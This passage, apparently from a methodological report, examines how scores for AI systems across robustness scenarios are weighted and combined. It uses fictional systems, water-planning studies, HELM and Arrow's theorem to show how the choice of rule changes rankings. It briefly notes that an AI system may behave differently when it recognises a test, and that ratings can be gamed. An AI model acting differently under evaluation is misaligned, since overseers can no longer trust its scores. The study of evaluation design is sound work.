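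They also tried keeping only three relatively independent benchmarks. Tau fell to 0.837, and five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. After comparing results like these with those from an experiment on random weights, they concluded that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the weighting does. That is unsurprising, since removing a benchmark cuts its weight to zero.

 

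The participation ratio ignores the sign of a correlation because the formula squares r. A correlation of −0.96 therefore also gives 1.04, although the two scenarios would rank the systems in nearly opposite orders. The four columns of the fictional table have a ratio of only about 1.2, largely because hostile pressure exactly reverses the order in ordinary use. Dropping hostile pressure as redundant would be a serious mistake. Sha and Zhao advise keeping benchmarks with strong negative correlations and treating only strong positive ones as possible duplicates.

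The ratio also depends on which systems are in the table. Cutting the number of models from 153 to 10 lowered the ratio for one coding benchmark from 29 to 7, so the scenarios in a robustness rating that compares five or six systems could appear more redundant than they are. Two scenarios that give similar results for today's systems may also test different abilities that happen to improve together. A future system could then do well in one and badly in the other.

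Scenario names are not much of a guide to which scenarios measure different skills, either. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software functions, has 20 categories, but *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao) found that they formed only seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript largely measured the same skill. *BenchScope* is a preprint with some placeholder entries in its reference list, so its exact figures deserve a little caution.

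### Overlap between image corruptions

Researchers had already met this problem in image classification. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, tested whether training a model to cope with one kind of image damage also helped it cope with another. This is more direct than measuring correlation because it changes the model and observes the effect, but it takes much more work.

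The *overlapping score* compares three otherwise identical models, one trained on pictures with corruption 1, one on pictures with corruption 2, and one on clean pictures. Suppose that training on blur raises a model's robustness to noise by 0.10, while training on noise raises it by 0.20. The first gain is half the second. If training on noise also provides 60% of the robustness to blur that training on blur does, the score is the average of 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.55. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and the formula sets negative results to 0.

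ImageNet-C gives equal weight to 15 corruptions, but the noises, blurs and others that damage fine texture overlap considerably. This group contains eight of the 15 (three noises, four blurs and "pixelate"), so it has 53% of the weight. Laugros and colleagues compared a standard model with four already shown to be more robust on ImageNet-C. The four reduced the error score by 10 to 22 points on those eight corruptions, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven. A good overall score therefore mostly reflected progress on one family of corruptions.

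In their other 2021 paper, Laugros and colleagues tested whether a better-balanced set of corruptions would better predict performance on different pictures. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories and built thousands of small benchmarks from them. They then compared 21 models' results on these benchmarks with the same models' results on five image collections that included sketches, artworks and unusual photographs. The average correlation between the two was 0.740 when a benchmark had 12 corruptions split evenly among the six categories, and 0.680 for the most uneven sets.

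Covering more categories also helped. The average correlation was 0.668 with six corruptions from two categories and 0.716 with one from each of the six categories. These gains are modest, and existing benchmarks still did better on two of the five collections, although only slightly on one. But the experiment judged sets of scenarios by whether their results predict performance in conditions outside the set, which is a sensible standard.

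### Sharing weight between similar scenarios

Removing near-duplicates can make the result less precise, because a second measurement of the same ability can add precision. Another option is to keep both scenarios and have them share weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out conditions for such a scheme. Every task should have some weight, similar tasks should have similar weights, and small changes to a task should have small effects. Adding a near-copy of a task should barely affect the weights of tasks unlike it.

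Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that keeping a group's total weight almost the same when someone adds another near-copy conflicts with treating similar tasks alike. In one of their examples, two almost identical points end up with weights of 1/4 and 1/8. They therefore drop the requirement that the total stay almost the same, and let the weights of tasks near the new one shift. Their method also needs the designer to supply a measure of how similar the tasks are, and the mathematics cannot be used to check whether that measure is good.

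*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measures the similarity between benchmarks using their written descriptions. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1. A benchmark's *density* is the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks in the set, including its similarity of 1 to itself. Its weight is proportional to 1 divided by its density, so benchmarks that are similar to many others count for less.

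The fictional table shows both the benefit and the difficulty. Suppose again that it has two hostile scenarios with identical scores, and that the other three scenarios have no similarity to them or to each other. The result depends on how similar the designer considers the two attacks:

| Similarity of the two hostile scenarios | Their combined weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same) | 25% | 71.5 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
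| 0.5 | 31% | 68.3 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 40% | 63.2 | 66.4 | 66.0 |

With a similarity of 1, each hostile scenario has a density of 2 and gets half the weight of an ordinary scenario, so A wins as it did before the split. With a similarity of 0, B wins. With a similarity of 0.5, C wins narrowly. Density weighting removes the effect of exact copies, but for partial copies the winner can depend on the similarity measure.

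Lin and Lin tested their method on scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and recalculated the ranking. Models moved 5.9 places on average when ranked by a simple average of standardised scores, and 1.95 places under a method that adjusted for benchmark difficulty but weighted all benchmarks equally. Adding density weights reduced this to 0.63, though one model still moved 44 places. When the copies' descriptions were reworded, the average with density weights was 0.96.

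Density weighting did worse than equal weighting when few models had scores on the copies. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had the copied scores, density weighting moved models by 0.76 places on average, compared with 0.68 for equal weighting. Density weighting splits the original's weight equally among the original and its four copies, so a model with only the original score loses four-fifths of the weight the group should have in its result. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating densities separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it had scores for, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places. Testers can avoid the problem by running every system in every scenario.

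Density weighting made the rankings more stable, but it did not clearly make them more accurate. When Lin and Lin withheld some benchmarks and used the rest to predict how models would rank on them, density weighting and equal weighting did about equally well. They also note that their method mainly detects near-identical entries and does not balance broad topics. It might therefore do little to correct ImageNet-C's emphasis on texture damage.

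### Limits of a fixed set

Even a carefully chosen set becomes less useful as systems improve. Once every system scores 100 in a scenario, that scenario no longer affects their order under a weighted mean, but it does bring their overall scores closer together. If its weight is 0.2, the gaps from the other scenarios shrink by a fifth. It also raises every system's overall score, which may lift a mediocre system over a pass mark.

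Sha and Zhao saw signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well agents repair real software. As the agents' average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, the participation ratio fell by 28%. The decline disappeared when they looked only at 70 tasks whose results had stayed about equally varied, so it seems to have come at least partly from tasks that most agents had learned to solve.

However, an easy scenario is sometimes worth keeping. Lin and Lin point out that a benchmark may still separate weaker models even if all the leading ones do well on it. When they used all eligible benchmarks instead of a selection of ten, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings on withheld benchmarks rose from about 0.80 to 0.84. The improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant after they removed benchmarks with inconsistent test settings. A buyer choosing between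 cheap, small models may well need scenarios that are trivial for the best systems.

Developers also tune their systems to tests they know. Laugros and colleagues tried their four robust image models on two corruptions that did not overlap with anything in ImageNet-C, one covering the edges of the picture and the other a random square within it. Three of the four models did worse than the standard model on both. The developers of at least two of those three had used ImageNet-C as a reference for robustness. Better results on a known set can therefore come with worse results on corruptions outside it, though this does not prove that tuning caused the losses. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make its score a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

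Testers can make it harder for developers to tune systems to the test by keeping some scenarios secret or drawing them at random from a large pool, as Euro NCAP does with its verification tests. But changing the scenarios makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's, and outsiders cannot check a secret set for near-duplicates. Testers could at least publish how many secret scenarios there are of each kind and how strongly results correlate between them.

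## How are scores from different scenarios combined?

Once testers have run every system in every scenario, the choice of aggregation rule is enough on its own to put any of the three fictional systems first. In ordinary use, with degraded input, in an unfamiliar setting and under hostile pressure, A scores 98, 86, 72 and 30. B scores 78, 72, 66 and 58, and C scores 90, 80, 60 and 50. With equal weights, some common rules give these results:

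| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.5 | 68.5 | 70.0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 65.3 | 68.1 | 68.2 | C |
| Share of scenarios at 55 or above | 75% | 100% | 75% | B |
| Share of scenarios at 70 or above | 75% | 50% | 50% | A |
| Worst score | 30 | 58 | 50 | B |
| Mean of the worst half | 51 | 62 | 55 | B |
| Half best score, half worst score | 64 | 68 | 70 | C |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 28 | 20 | 12 | C |

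A comes first twice, and B and C each come first three times. This tally means little, because adding another threshold to the table could change it.

### Three steps in every rule

McPhail and colleagues compared eleven rules from planning under uncertainty and showed that all follow the same three steps. The first step leaves each score as it is, converts it to a pass or a fail, or converts it to a *regret*, the gap between a system's score in a scenario and the best score any compared system reached there. The second step selects which scenarios count. The third summarises the remaining values, usually with a mean, or uses the value directly if only one remains.

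| Rule | 1. Transform | 2. Select | 3. Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | none | all | weighted mean |
| Geometric mean | none | all | geometric mean |
| Share above a threshold | pass or fail | all | mean |
| Worst score | none | the worst | nothing to do |
| Mean of the worst part | none | the worst few | mean |
| Hurwicz's rule | none | the best and the worst | weighted mean |
| Largest regret | regret | the largest | nothing to do |

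The geometric mean and the mean of the worst part were not among the eleven, but they fit the scheme.

The second step works separately for each system. A's largest regret is under hostile pressure, B's is in ordinary use, and C's is in the unfamiliar setting. A rule that counts only the largest regret therefore has no fixed scenario weights. In effect, it puts all the weight on whichever scenario gives each system its largest regret.

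### Rules that count every scenario

The *weighted mean* estimates how often a system will succeed in use, if the weights match how often the scenarios occur. Decision theorists call the equal-weight version Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which holds that scenarios should count equally when nobody has grounds for thinking one likelier than another. The main weakness of the mean is that high scores in some scenarios can hide a very low score in another, as they do for A. Even if A's score under hostile pressure fell from 30 to 20, its mean of 69.0 would still be higher than B's.

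The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)^(1/4).

With unequal weights, testers raise each score to the power of its own weight before multiplying. This rule rewards balance because the combined score depends on the proportion by which each score rises or falls. A scores 98 in ordinary use and 30 under hostile pressure, so with equal weights, one extra point under hostile pressure helps it about as much as 3.3 extra points in ordinary use. Under the plain mean, an extra point helps equally in either scenario.

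A score of zero in any scenario makes the geometric mean zero, even if the zero came from a handful of tasks. The geometric mean can also give different rankings depending on whether testers record successes or failures. A's failure rates are 2%, 14%, 28% and 70%, and their geometric mean is 15.3%, compared with 25.1% for C and 30.6% for B. Lower is better for failure rates, so A now comes first and B last, although the test results are identical. A's 2% failure rate in ordinary use pulls its result down, just as its 30% success rate under attack did before. The plain mean gives the same ranking whether testers record successes or failures.

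The *share of scenarios above a threshold* counts passes:

share = number of scenarios with a score of at least t ÷ number of scenarios.

Planners call this a *satisficing* measure, after Herbert Simon's observation that people often look for an option that meets their requirements rather than the best one. McPhail and colleagues recommend it when a requirement must be met, such as a city's water supply covering demand. It also lets testers set a separate pass mark for each scenario, so the scores don't need to be on the same scale.

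The share of scenarios passed ignores how far each score is from the pass threshold. With a threshold of 55, C's 50 under hostile pressure counts the same as A's 30. Ties are common because with four scenarios the share can take only five values. Changing the threshold can also change the winner, since B is first at 55 and A is first at 70. C is never first on its own at any threshold, although it wins under three of the other rules.

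### Rules that count only some scenarios

A system's *worst score* is the lowest number in its row. The *maximin* rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, chooses the system with the highest worst score. The rule is appealing because it comes close to a guarantee. B, for example, completed at least 58% of its tasks in every scenario tested. But the rule ignores a system's other scores. A system that scored 59 in all four scenarios would rank above B, even though B would beat it by 19, 13 and 7 points in three scenarios and trail by one point in the fourth.

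The *mean of the worst part* softens this by averaging a system's lowest few scores:

mean of the worst part = sum of the k lowest scores ÷ k.

The mean of the k worst scores is the worst score if k is 1, and the plain mean if k is the number of scenarios. The main objection is that the choice of k is arbitrary. In the fictional table, however, the choice hardly matters, since B comes first when k is 1, 2 or 3, and A comes first only when k is 4.

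The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing a system's worst and best scores:

Hurwicz score = α × worst score + (1 − α) × best score.

The number α, between 0 and 1, represents how pessimistic the decision-maker is. A comes first if α is below about 0.29, C comes first between there and 0.6, and B comes first above 0.6. It is hard to justify an α of 0.5 over 0.65, but here that choice puts C first instead of B. People may just use the default, which is 0.5 in the software package rapid.robustness. Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues also weight the best and worst scores equally in *Solving the robustness puzzle*. The rule ignores every score between those two, so a system with scores of 90, 50, 50 and 50 would tie with C.

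The *largest regret* measures how far behind the best available system a buyer could end up:

regret in a scenario = best score by any compared system − this system's score.

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule, usually called *minimax regret*, in 1951. The system with the smallest largest regret ranks first.

| System | Ordinary use | Degraded input | Unfamiliar setting | Hostile pressure | Largest regret |
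|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

C is not the best system in any of the four scenarios, but it is never more than 12 points behind the best. That suits a buyer who can choose only one system and doesn't know which conditions the system will face. Regret counts missed opportunities as well as failures. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city that worries about paying for expensive water infrastructure it may not need.

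The weakness of minimax regret is that the result depends on which competitors are in the table. Suppose a vendor enters a specialised system, F, which scores 73 under hostile pressure and 40 in every other scenario. F's largest regret is 58, so it comes last. But it raises the best score under hostile pressure by 15 points, which increases C's largest regret to 23. B's largest regret remains 20, so B replaces C in first place, although nobody has changed or retested either system.

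*Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* distinguishes regret relative to the best alternative from regret relative to an option's own performance in the scenario that planners consider the best estimate. By the second measure, with ordinary use as the best estimate, the largest regrets are 68 for A, 40 for C and 20 for B, so B ranks first. A rating that reports "regret" should therefore say which measure it uses.

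### When strength in one scenario can make up for failure in another

These rules differ mainly in how much *compensation* they allow, meaning how far a good result in one scenario can make up for a bad one elsewhere. There are many settings between full compensation and none. One way to see this is to raise each score to a power p, average the results, and take the pth root:

power mean = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p).

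The power mean with exponent p equals the plain mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the worst score as p becomes very negative. System A ranks first when p is 1, and system C ranks narrowly first with the geometric mean. When p is −1, which gives the harmonic mean, system B ranks first with 67.7, followed by C with 66.4 and A with 57.9.

Letting good scores in some scenarios fully offset bad scores in others makes sense when the failures are similar, recoverable, and borne by the same people. A company that uses AI to transcribe its meetings may care only about how many words its staff have to correct. If a system makes more errors in noisy rooms but saves enough corrections in quiet ones, the company is better off with it. A mean weighted by the number of words spoken in each kind of room is then about right.

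Compensation makes much less sense when a failure is irreversible. McPhail and colleagues advise more cautious rules where failure has severe consequences, and contrast a city running out of water with a disappointing stream-restoration project. An AI system that deletes a customer's only copy of their records can't make up for it by answering routine questions well. Compensation is also doubtful when the benefits and losses fall on different people. If A serves most customers very well but attackers use it to steal from a few, those few gain little from the good service the others receive.

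Hostile pressure raises a further problem, because attackers choose when and where it occurs. Someone trying to make A fail will target the conditions in which it fails seven tasks in ten, so its 98% score in ordinary use won't protect it. The better an attack works, the more often attackers are likely to repeat it, so a weight based on how common attacks are today may be too low for a system as vulnerable as A.

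A compromise is to require a minimum score in every scenario and then rank the systems that pass by their means. This seems sensible for many purchases, but the result depends heavily on the exact minimum. With a minimum of 50, A drops out and C beats B by 70.0 to 68.5. However, C's lowest score is exactly 50, so one more failure in a hundred attacked tasks would eliminate it. With a minimum of 55, only B passes.

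### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

One objection to worst-case rules is that they give up too much ordinary performance to improve one bad result, as when the 59-point system ranks above B. The whole rating also depends on a single scenario, which may be badly measured or very unlikely.

The complaint about measurement is serious. If each scenario has 50 tasks, B's score of 58 under hostile pressure has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 7 points, while B's mean across all four scenarios has a standard error of only about 3. B's 8-point lead over C on the worst score could easily be due to chance.

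The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, because it is often the one that chance has lowered most. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 60% in each of ten scenarios. With 50 tasks per scenario, its lowest measured score will average about 49%. A second system, with a true rate of 55% in one scenario and 90% in the other nine, will have a lowest score of about 55% on average. The second system will usually rank higher under a worst-case rule despite its lower true minimum, so such rules can penalise the even performance they are meant to reward.

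Testers can fix much of this by running more tasks, mostly in the scenarios where systems did worst. Running four times as many tasks halves the standard error. Testers should base the final score only on the new tasks, because otherwise the unlucky results that prompted the extra testing will still lower it.

They can also avoid relying on a single result by using the mean of the worst half or a high percentile of regret. In the case studies by McPhail and colleagues, the 90th percentile of regret and the maximum agreed on 96% to 98% of the comparisons between options. This suggests that the most extreme scenarios had little influence on the rankings, but each study had at least 28 scenarios. The finding may not apply to a set of four, which is too small to leave out the most extreme tenth.

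Regret also helps when every system does badly in a scenario. Suppose testers add one in which nearly all of a system's tools are down, and A, B and C complete 5%, 4% and 3% of their tasks. A now ranks first by worst score, and its collapse under attack no longer affects that ranking. But the regrets in the new scenario are only 0, 1 and 2 points, so the largest regrets remain 28, 20 and 12, and C still ranks first by regret.

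Whether planning for the worst tested case is too cautious depends on the stakes and on who chooses the conditions. Against attackers, it may not even be cautious, since they can look for attacks that the testers never tried. For a mostly harmless job with random disturbances, it probably is too cautious, and a buyer could instead use a mean or allow a range of probabilities for each scenario.

### Putting scores on a common scale

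Most of these rules compare or add scores from different scenarios, so the scores have to be in comparable units. Suppose testers recorded hostile pressure as the number of tasks completed out of 1,000 and the other scenarios as percentages. A's 30 would become 300, B's 58 would become 580, and C's 50 would become 500. The plain means would be 139 for A, 199 for B and 182.5 for C, so B would win because the units changed. Multiplying a scenario's scores by ten has the same effect on the ranking as making its weight ten times as large relative to the others.

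Testers therefore *normalise* the scores, which means converting them to a common scale. A popular method sets the lowest score in each column to 0 and the highest to 100, and spaces the others proportionally in between. The fictional table doesn't need this because its scores are already percentages, but applying the method anyway gives means of 75.0 for A, 47.1 for C and 37.5 for B. The order stays the same, but A's lead over C grows from 1.5 points to about 28.

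This happens because the method divides each column by its range. Scores range over 28 points under hostile pressure but only 12 in the unfamiliar setting, so a point under hostile pressure counts for less than half as much as a point in the unfamiliar setting. In terms of the original scores, the weight on hostile pressure falls from 25% to about 15%, while the weight on the unfamiliar setting rises to about 35%. The method takes the most weight from the scenario that separates the systems most, which is hard to justify if a buyer cares about large differences under attack.

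The ranges also depend on which systems take part. Suppose that a poor system, E, enters with scores of 40, 36, 32 and 30. A, B and C all dominate E, so nobody has a reason to buy it, but it widens the ranges of the first three columns and leaves the range for hostile pressure unchanged. After normalisation, A falls from first to third with a score of 75.0, behind B with 80.6 and C with 78.9.

Fixed reference points avoid this, because adding a competitor doesn't change the existing scores. For example, 0 could represent a simple scripted program's performance in a scenario and 100 a trained employee's. The reference points would still affect the weights, as AlexNet's error rates do in ImageNet-C, but people could debate them before seeing which system wins.

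Dividing a whole column by any positive number changes every system's geometric mean by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. If ImageNet-C had used geometric means, the fictional model Q would have beaten P whatever the reference model was, because Q's geometric mean is √(60 × 27), or about 40.2, P's is √(50 × 35), or about 41.8, and lower is better. Subtracting a baseline can still change the ranking.

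Win rates and voting rules use only the order of the systems within each scenario, so they need no normalisation but do not reflect the size of the gaps between scores.

### How often the rules disagree on real problems

The fictional systems have opposite strengths, so they exaggerate how much the rule matters if real options tend to be good or bad across the board. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from water planning rather than AI. McPhail and colleagues ranked the options in three case studies:

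- In southern Adelaide, Australia, they ranked 72 plans for adding desalination plants, rainwater tanks and other sources, using 125 scenarios. The measure was the share of years in which supply met demand.
- At Lake Como in Italy, they ranked 19 policies for releasing water, using 28 climate scenarios. They measured how often the lake stayed below flood level and, separately, how much of the demand for irrigation water it met.
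- On the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, they ranked 11 flood-protection plans by damage and by casualties, using 3,000 scenarios.

For every two rules, they calculated the percentage of pairs of options that both rules put in the same order. If there are no ties, 100% means identical rankings, 50% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0, and 0% means reversed rankings. Some of the results were:

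| Rules compared | Adelaide | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Mean and Hurwicz's rule | 90% | 95% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Mean and worst score | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best score and worst score | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Mean and shortfall below own median | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |
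| Mean and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

The mean, the largest regret and Hurwicz's rule mostly gave similar results. One reason may be that the options differed in much the same way in every scenario. A plan with more desalination plants presumably supplies more water in any climate, and a policy that keeps Lake Como low protects against floods in any climate. Small and large AI models from the same family might also differ consistently across scenarios, but systems with different designs or safeguards might not.

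Two rankings can agree on 95% of pairs and still have different winners. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, and the rankings by the mean and by the largest regret did not match on nearly 130 of them.

Ranking by worst score did badly in Adelaide because many plans had 0% reliability in their worst scenario, so the rule could not separate them. The 41% figure overstates the conflict. McPhail and colleagues count two rules as agreeing on a pair only if both put the same option ahead or both call it a tie, so a tie under just one rule lowers the agreement without reversing the order. A set of stress tests that is too hard for every AI system would have the same effect.

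Peakedness measures whether an option's results cluster around the middle or spread towards the extremes, not whether they are good, so its disagreement with the mean is unsurprising. McPhail and colleagues conclude that the third step, the summary, has the most influence on whether rules agree. That is true of their eleven rules, some of which measure the shape of the results. Most AI ratings measure how good the results are, and for those the second step may matter more. The best-score and worst-score rules each use a single score, so there is nothing to summarise in the third step, yet they agreed on only 49% of pairs in two of the five comparisons.

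The 11% at Lake Como is harder to explain. The rule, *undesirable deviations*, adds up how far an option's worse-than-median results fall below its own median. McPhail and colleagues point out that climate change is expected to reduce the snowmelt that fills the lake for summer irrigation, but that the timing varies between scenarios. Release policies that store water differently are therefore affected unevenly, and this rule reflects the uneven losses while the mean does not.

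Such low agreement suggests that policies with better average results also tended to have bigger drops below their own medians. The fictional table shows a similar pattern. Total shortfalls are 56 for A, 30 for C and 14 for B, so ranking the systems by shortfall reverses their ranking by mean. A system that scored 20 in every scenario would have a perfect shortfall of 0. Huang and colleagues found that when they optimised reservoir policies directly for this measure, some reached values very close to zero, because the measure emphasises differences between results over the results themselves. AI developers who had to minimise it could do so by making a system worse in ordinary use.

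The agreement figures leave out the threshold rule, but *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) covers it. The study looked at how water utilities in North Carolina's Research Triangle region could manage droughts. The options combined rules for restricting demand and transferring water between utilities with savings and insurance against financial losses. The study compared two regret measures with two satisficing measures. The regret measures tended to agree with each other, according to McPhail and colleagues, but the choice of measure could substantially change which option ranked first.

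*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) lists the utilities' own requirements: reliability above 99%, restrictions less than 20% of the time, and worst-case costs below a 5% limit. Of the options that the four measures selected, only one met all three requirements. It was selected by a satisficing measure that covered several requirements at once. That measure probably used the utilities' requirements as its pass marks, which would make the result less impressive. Still, the utilities would have had to reject the options selected by the other measures, which is a good argument for asking users what they need before choosing a rule.

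Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) compared five robustness measures on European energy policy in *How robust is a robust policy?* and recommended using more than one. They found it especially useful to keep an option's mean separate from its spread, because combining them into a single number obscures the trade-off between them. For the fictional systems, that would mean publishing A's mean of 71.5 with the 68-point gap between its best and worst scores, and B's mean of 68.5 with its 20-point gap.

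## What changes if only the order within each scenario counts?

Some results are hard to put on a common scale. One scenario might measure the percentage of tasks completed, another the seconds a system takes to recover from an error, and a third a panel's ranking of the replies, which doesn't show how much better one reply is than another. An evaluator can still rank the systems within each scenario and combine those rankings, but the final order of any two systems can depend on which other systems are included.

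### Rules that use only the order

*Mean win rate* is the share of its rivals that a system beats in a scenario, averaged over the scenarios:

win rate in a scenario = rivals beaten ÷ number of rivals.

For the three fictional systems, with equal weights, it gives:

| System | Ordinary use | Degraded input | Unfamiliar setting | Hostile pressure | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
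| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

A now has twice the score of either rival, although its plain mean was only 1.5 points above C's. Its 30 under hostile pressure lowers its score no more than a 49 would have, because it comes last either way. That is a serious drawback in a robustness rating, since buyers often most need to know how far performance collapses.

The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781, gives a system one point for each rival it beats in each scenario and adds up the points. A gets 6, while B and C get 3 each. Dividing these totals by the maximum of 8 gives the mean win rates again, so the two rules produce the same ranking unless systems tie within a scenario.

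*Pairwise majority* compares two systems at a time and prefers the one that does better in more scenarios. A beats both B and C by three scenarios to one, and B and C tie at two each. The comparison between B and C does not depend on any other system, which is the rule's main attraction.

Its weakness is that the comparisons can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such a cycle in results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beats one of the others on two of the three measures, so none ranks first.

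They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, they searched many combinations of models and measures, so the figure doesn't show how often a typical comparison would produce a cycle. Their measures are criteria such as accuracy and speed rather than scenarios, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Why HELM adopted win rates and later dropped them

The best-known use of mean win rate in AI was in Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a family of leaderboards that began in 2022. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain that they considered it dubious to average scores across scenarios, because some scenarios counted exact matches with a correct answer while others measured partial overlap with a reference text. A win rate still has a clear meaning when the scales differ. They also acknowledged that a win rate can't be interpreted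 on its own, because it depends on which models are compared.

The fictional table shows what this can lead to. Suppose that system D is now a slightly weaker copy of C, with scores of 89, 79, 59 and 49. (The earlier version of D, with 85, 75, 58 and 45, would have exactly the same effect, because it takes the same place in every scenario.)

| System | Mean win rate without D | Mean win rate with D |
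|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.583 |
| D | – | 0.250 |

B and C were tied, and now C is well ahead because it beats its own copy in all four scenarios, while B beats that copy in only two. Neither B nor C has changed, so a buyer choosing between them has learned nothing new about either.

C's developer could go further by entering four copies of C, all weaker than C and each a point weaker than the last. C's mean win rate would then rise to 0.792, while A would stay at 0.750 and lose first place to C.

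Under pairwise majority, B and C would stay tied no matter how many copies were added. But B also ties with D, and C beats D in every scenario, so no ranking can match all three results.

Real leaderboards have the same problem. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on MMLU's high-school world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. They then added a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

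In *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), HELM's developers switched from mean win rate to mean score for ranking models, because the win rate depends on the set of models and small variations in scores can invert ranks. The second problem can arise with C and D. If D gained two points in every scenario, it would overtake C in each one, and C's mean win rate would fall from 0.583 to 0.250, dropping it from second place to last. C's mean score would still be 70.0, and by that measure C would still rank above B.

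Xu and colleagues converted one scenario's marks from a 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale so that they could average scores across scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest mean score (0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.674), mainly because it scored high in one mathematics scenario. In the other four scenarios, Claude was the best model twice and Gemini never was.

Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, also reported mean scores for a later leaderboard on Arabic. According to the centre's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. The existing leaderboards remain available, but the centre will add no new evaluations.

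The original version of HELM also tested robustness, by altering test questions to see whether models still answered correctly. Liang and colleagues left the altered questions out of HELM Lite because the robustness results correlated well with ordinary accuracy. The alterations were fairly simple, though, and hostile pressure might have separated the models differently.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

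It is natural to look for a better rule that uses only the order, one that avoids both cycles and interference from other competitors. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any such rule has to give up something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes his conditions in terms of people ranking alternatives. For a rating, scenarios take the place of people and systems take the place of alternatives:

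- The rule works for every possible combination of scenario orders.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If one system beats another in every scenario, it ranks higher overall.
- No single scenario always determines the result whatever happens in the others.
- The order of two systems depends only on how those two compare in each scenario. This is known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

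With at least three systems and at least two scenarios, no rule based only on order can meet all five conditions. Mean win rate and the Borda count break the fifth, as adding D shows. Pairwise majority breaks the second. Ranking systems only by their order under hostile pressure meets all but the fourth.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use the sizes of the scores. A weighted mean of fixed scores gives C 70.0 and B 68.5 whether or not D takes part. Arrow excluded sizes because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of preference to another's. Test scores are sometimes easier to compare, since a completed task in one scenario may be worth about as much as a completed task in another. But some rules that use sizes, such as minimax regret and normalising by each column's range, can still rank two systems differently depending on which competitors take part.

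For each rule, the theorem guarantees only that some possible pattern of results causes trouble. That pattern may never occur, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular ranking is wrong. For example, if every scenario puts the systems in the same order, all sensible rules produce that order.

Researchers disagree about how far this matters in practice. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, say that the theorem applies directly to benchmarks such as HELM. Gordienko and colleagues reply that real measures don't produce every conceivable combination of orders, so the theorem can't be applied directly to a given benchmark. Both positions seem right for different purposes, since someone who has to fix a rule before testing can't know which combinations will turn up, while someone with a finished table can check whether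 it contains a troublesome one.

One pattern that prevents cycles is *single-peakedness*, which means the systems can be lined up so that each scenario has one best system and performance falls steadily with distance from it in either direction. The fictional table has this property without the unfamiliar setting. If the systems are lined up as A, C, B, performance falls from A to B under ordinary use and degraded input, and from B to A under hostile pressure. Adding the unfamiliar setting, where C is last, breaks the pattern because the middle system in the line can't be last in any scenario, and now each system is last in at least one.

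Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures in HELM's MMLU results. In 1,426 (41%), the orders were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, so pairwise majority would have worked well for those combinations. A set of stress tests might also have this structure if the systems ranged from capable but fragile to weaker but steady, though that would need checking.

### Varied tasks and stable rankings

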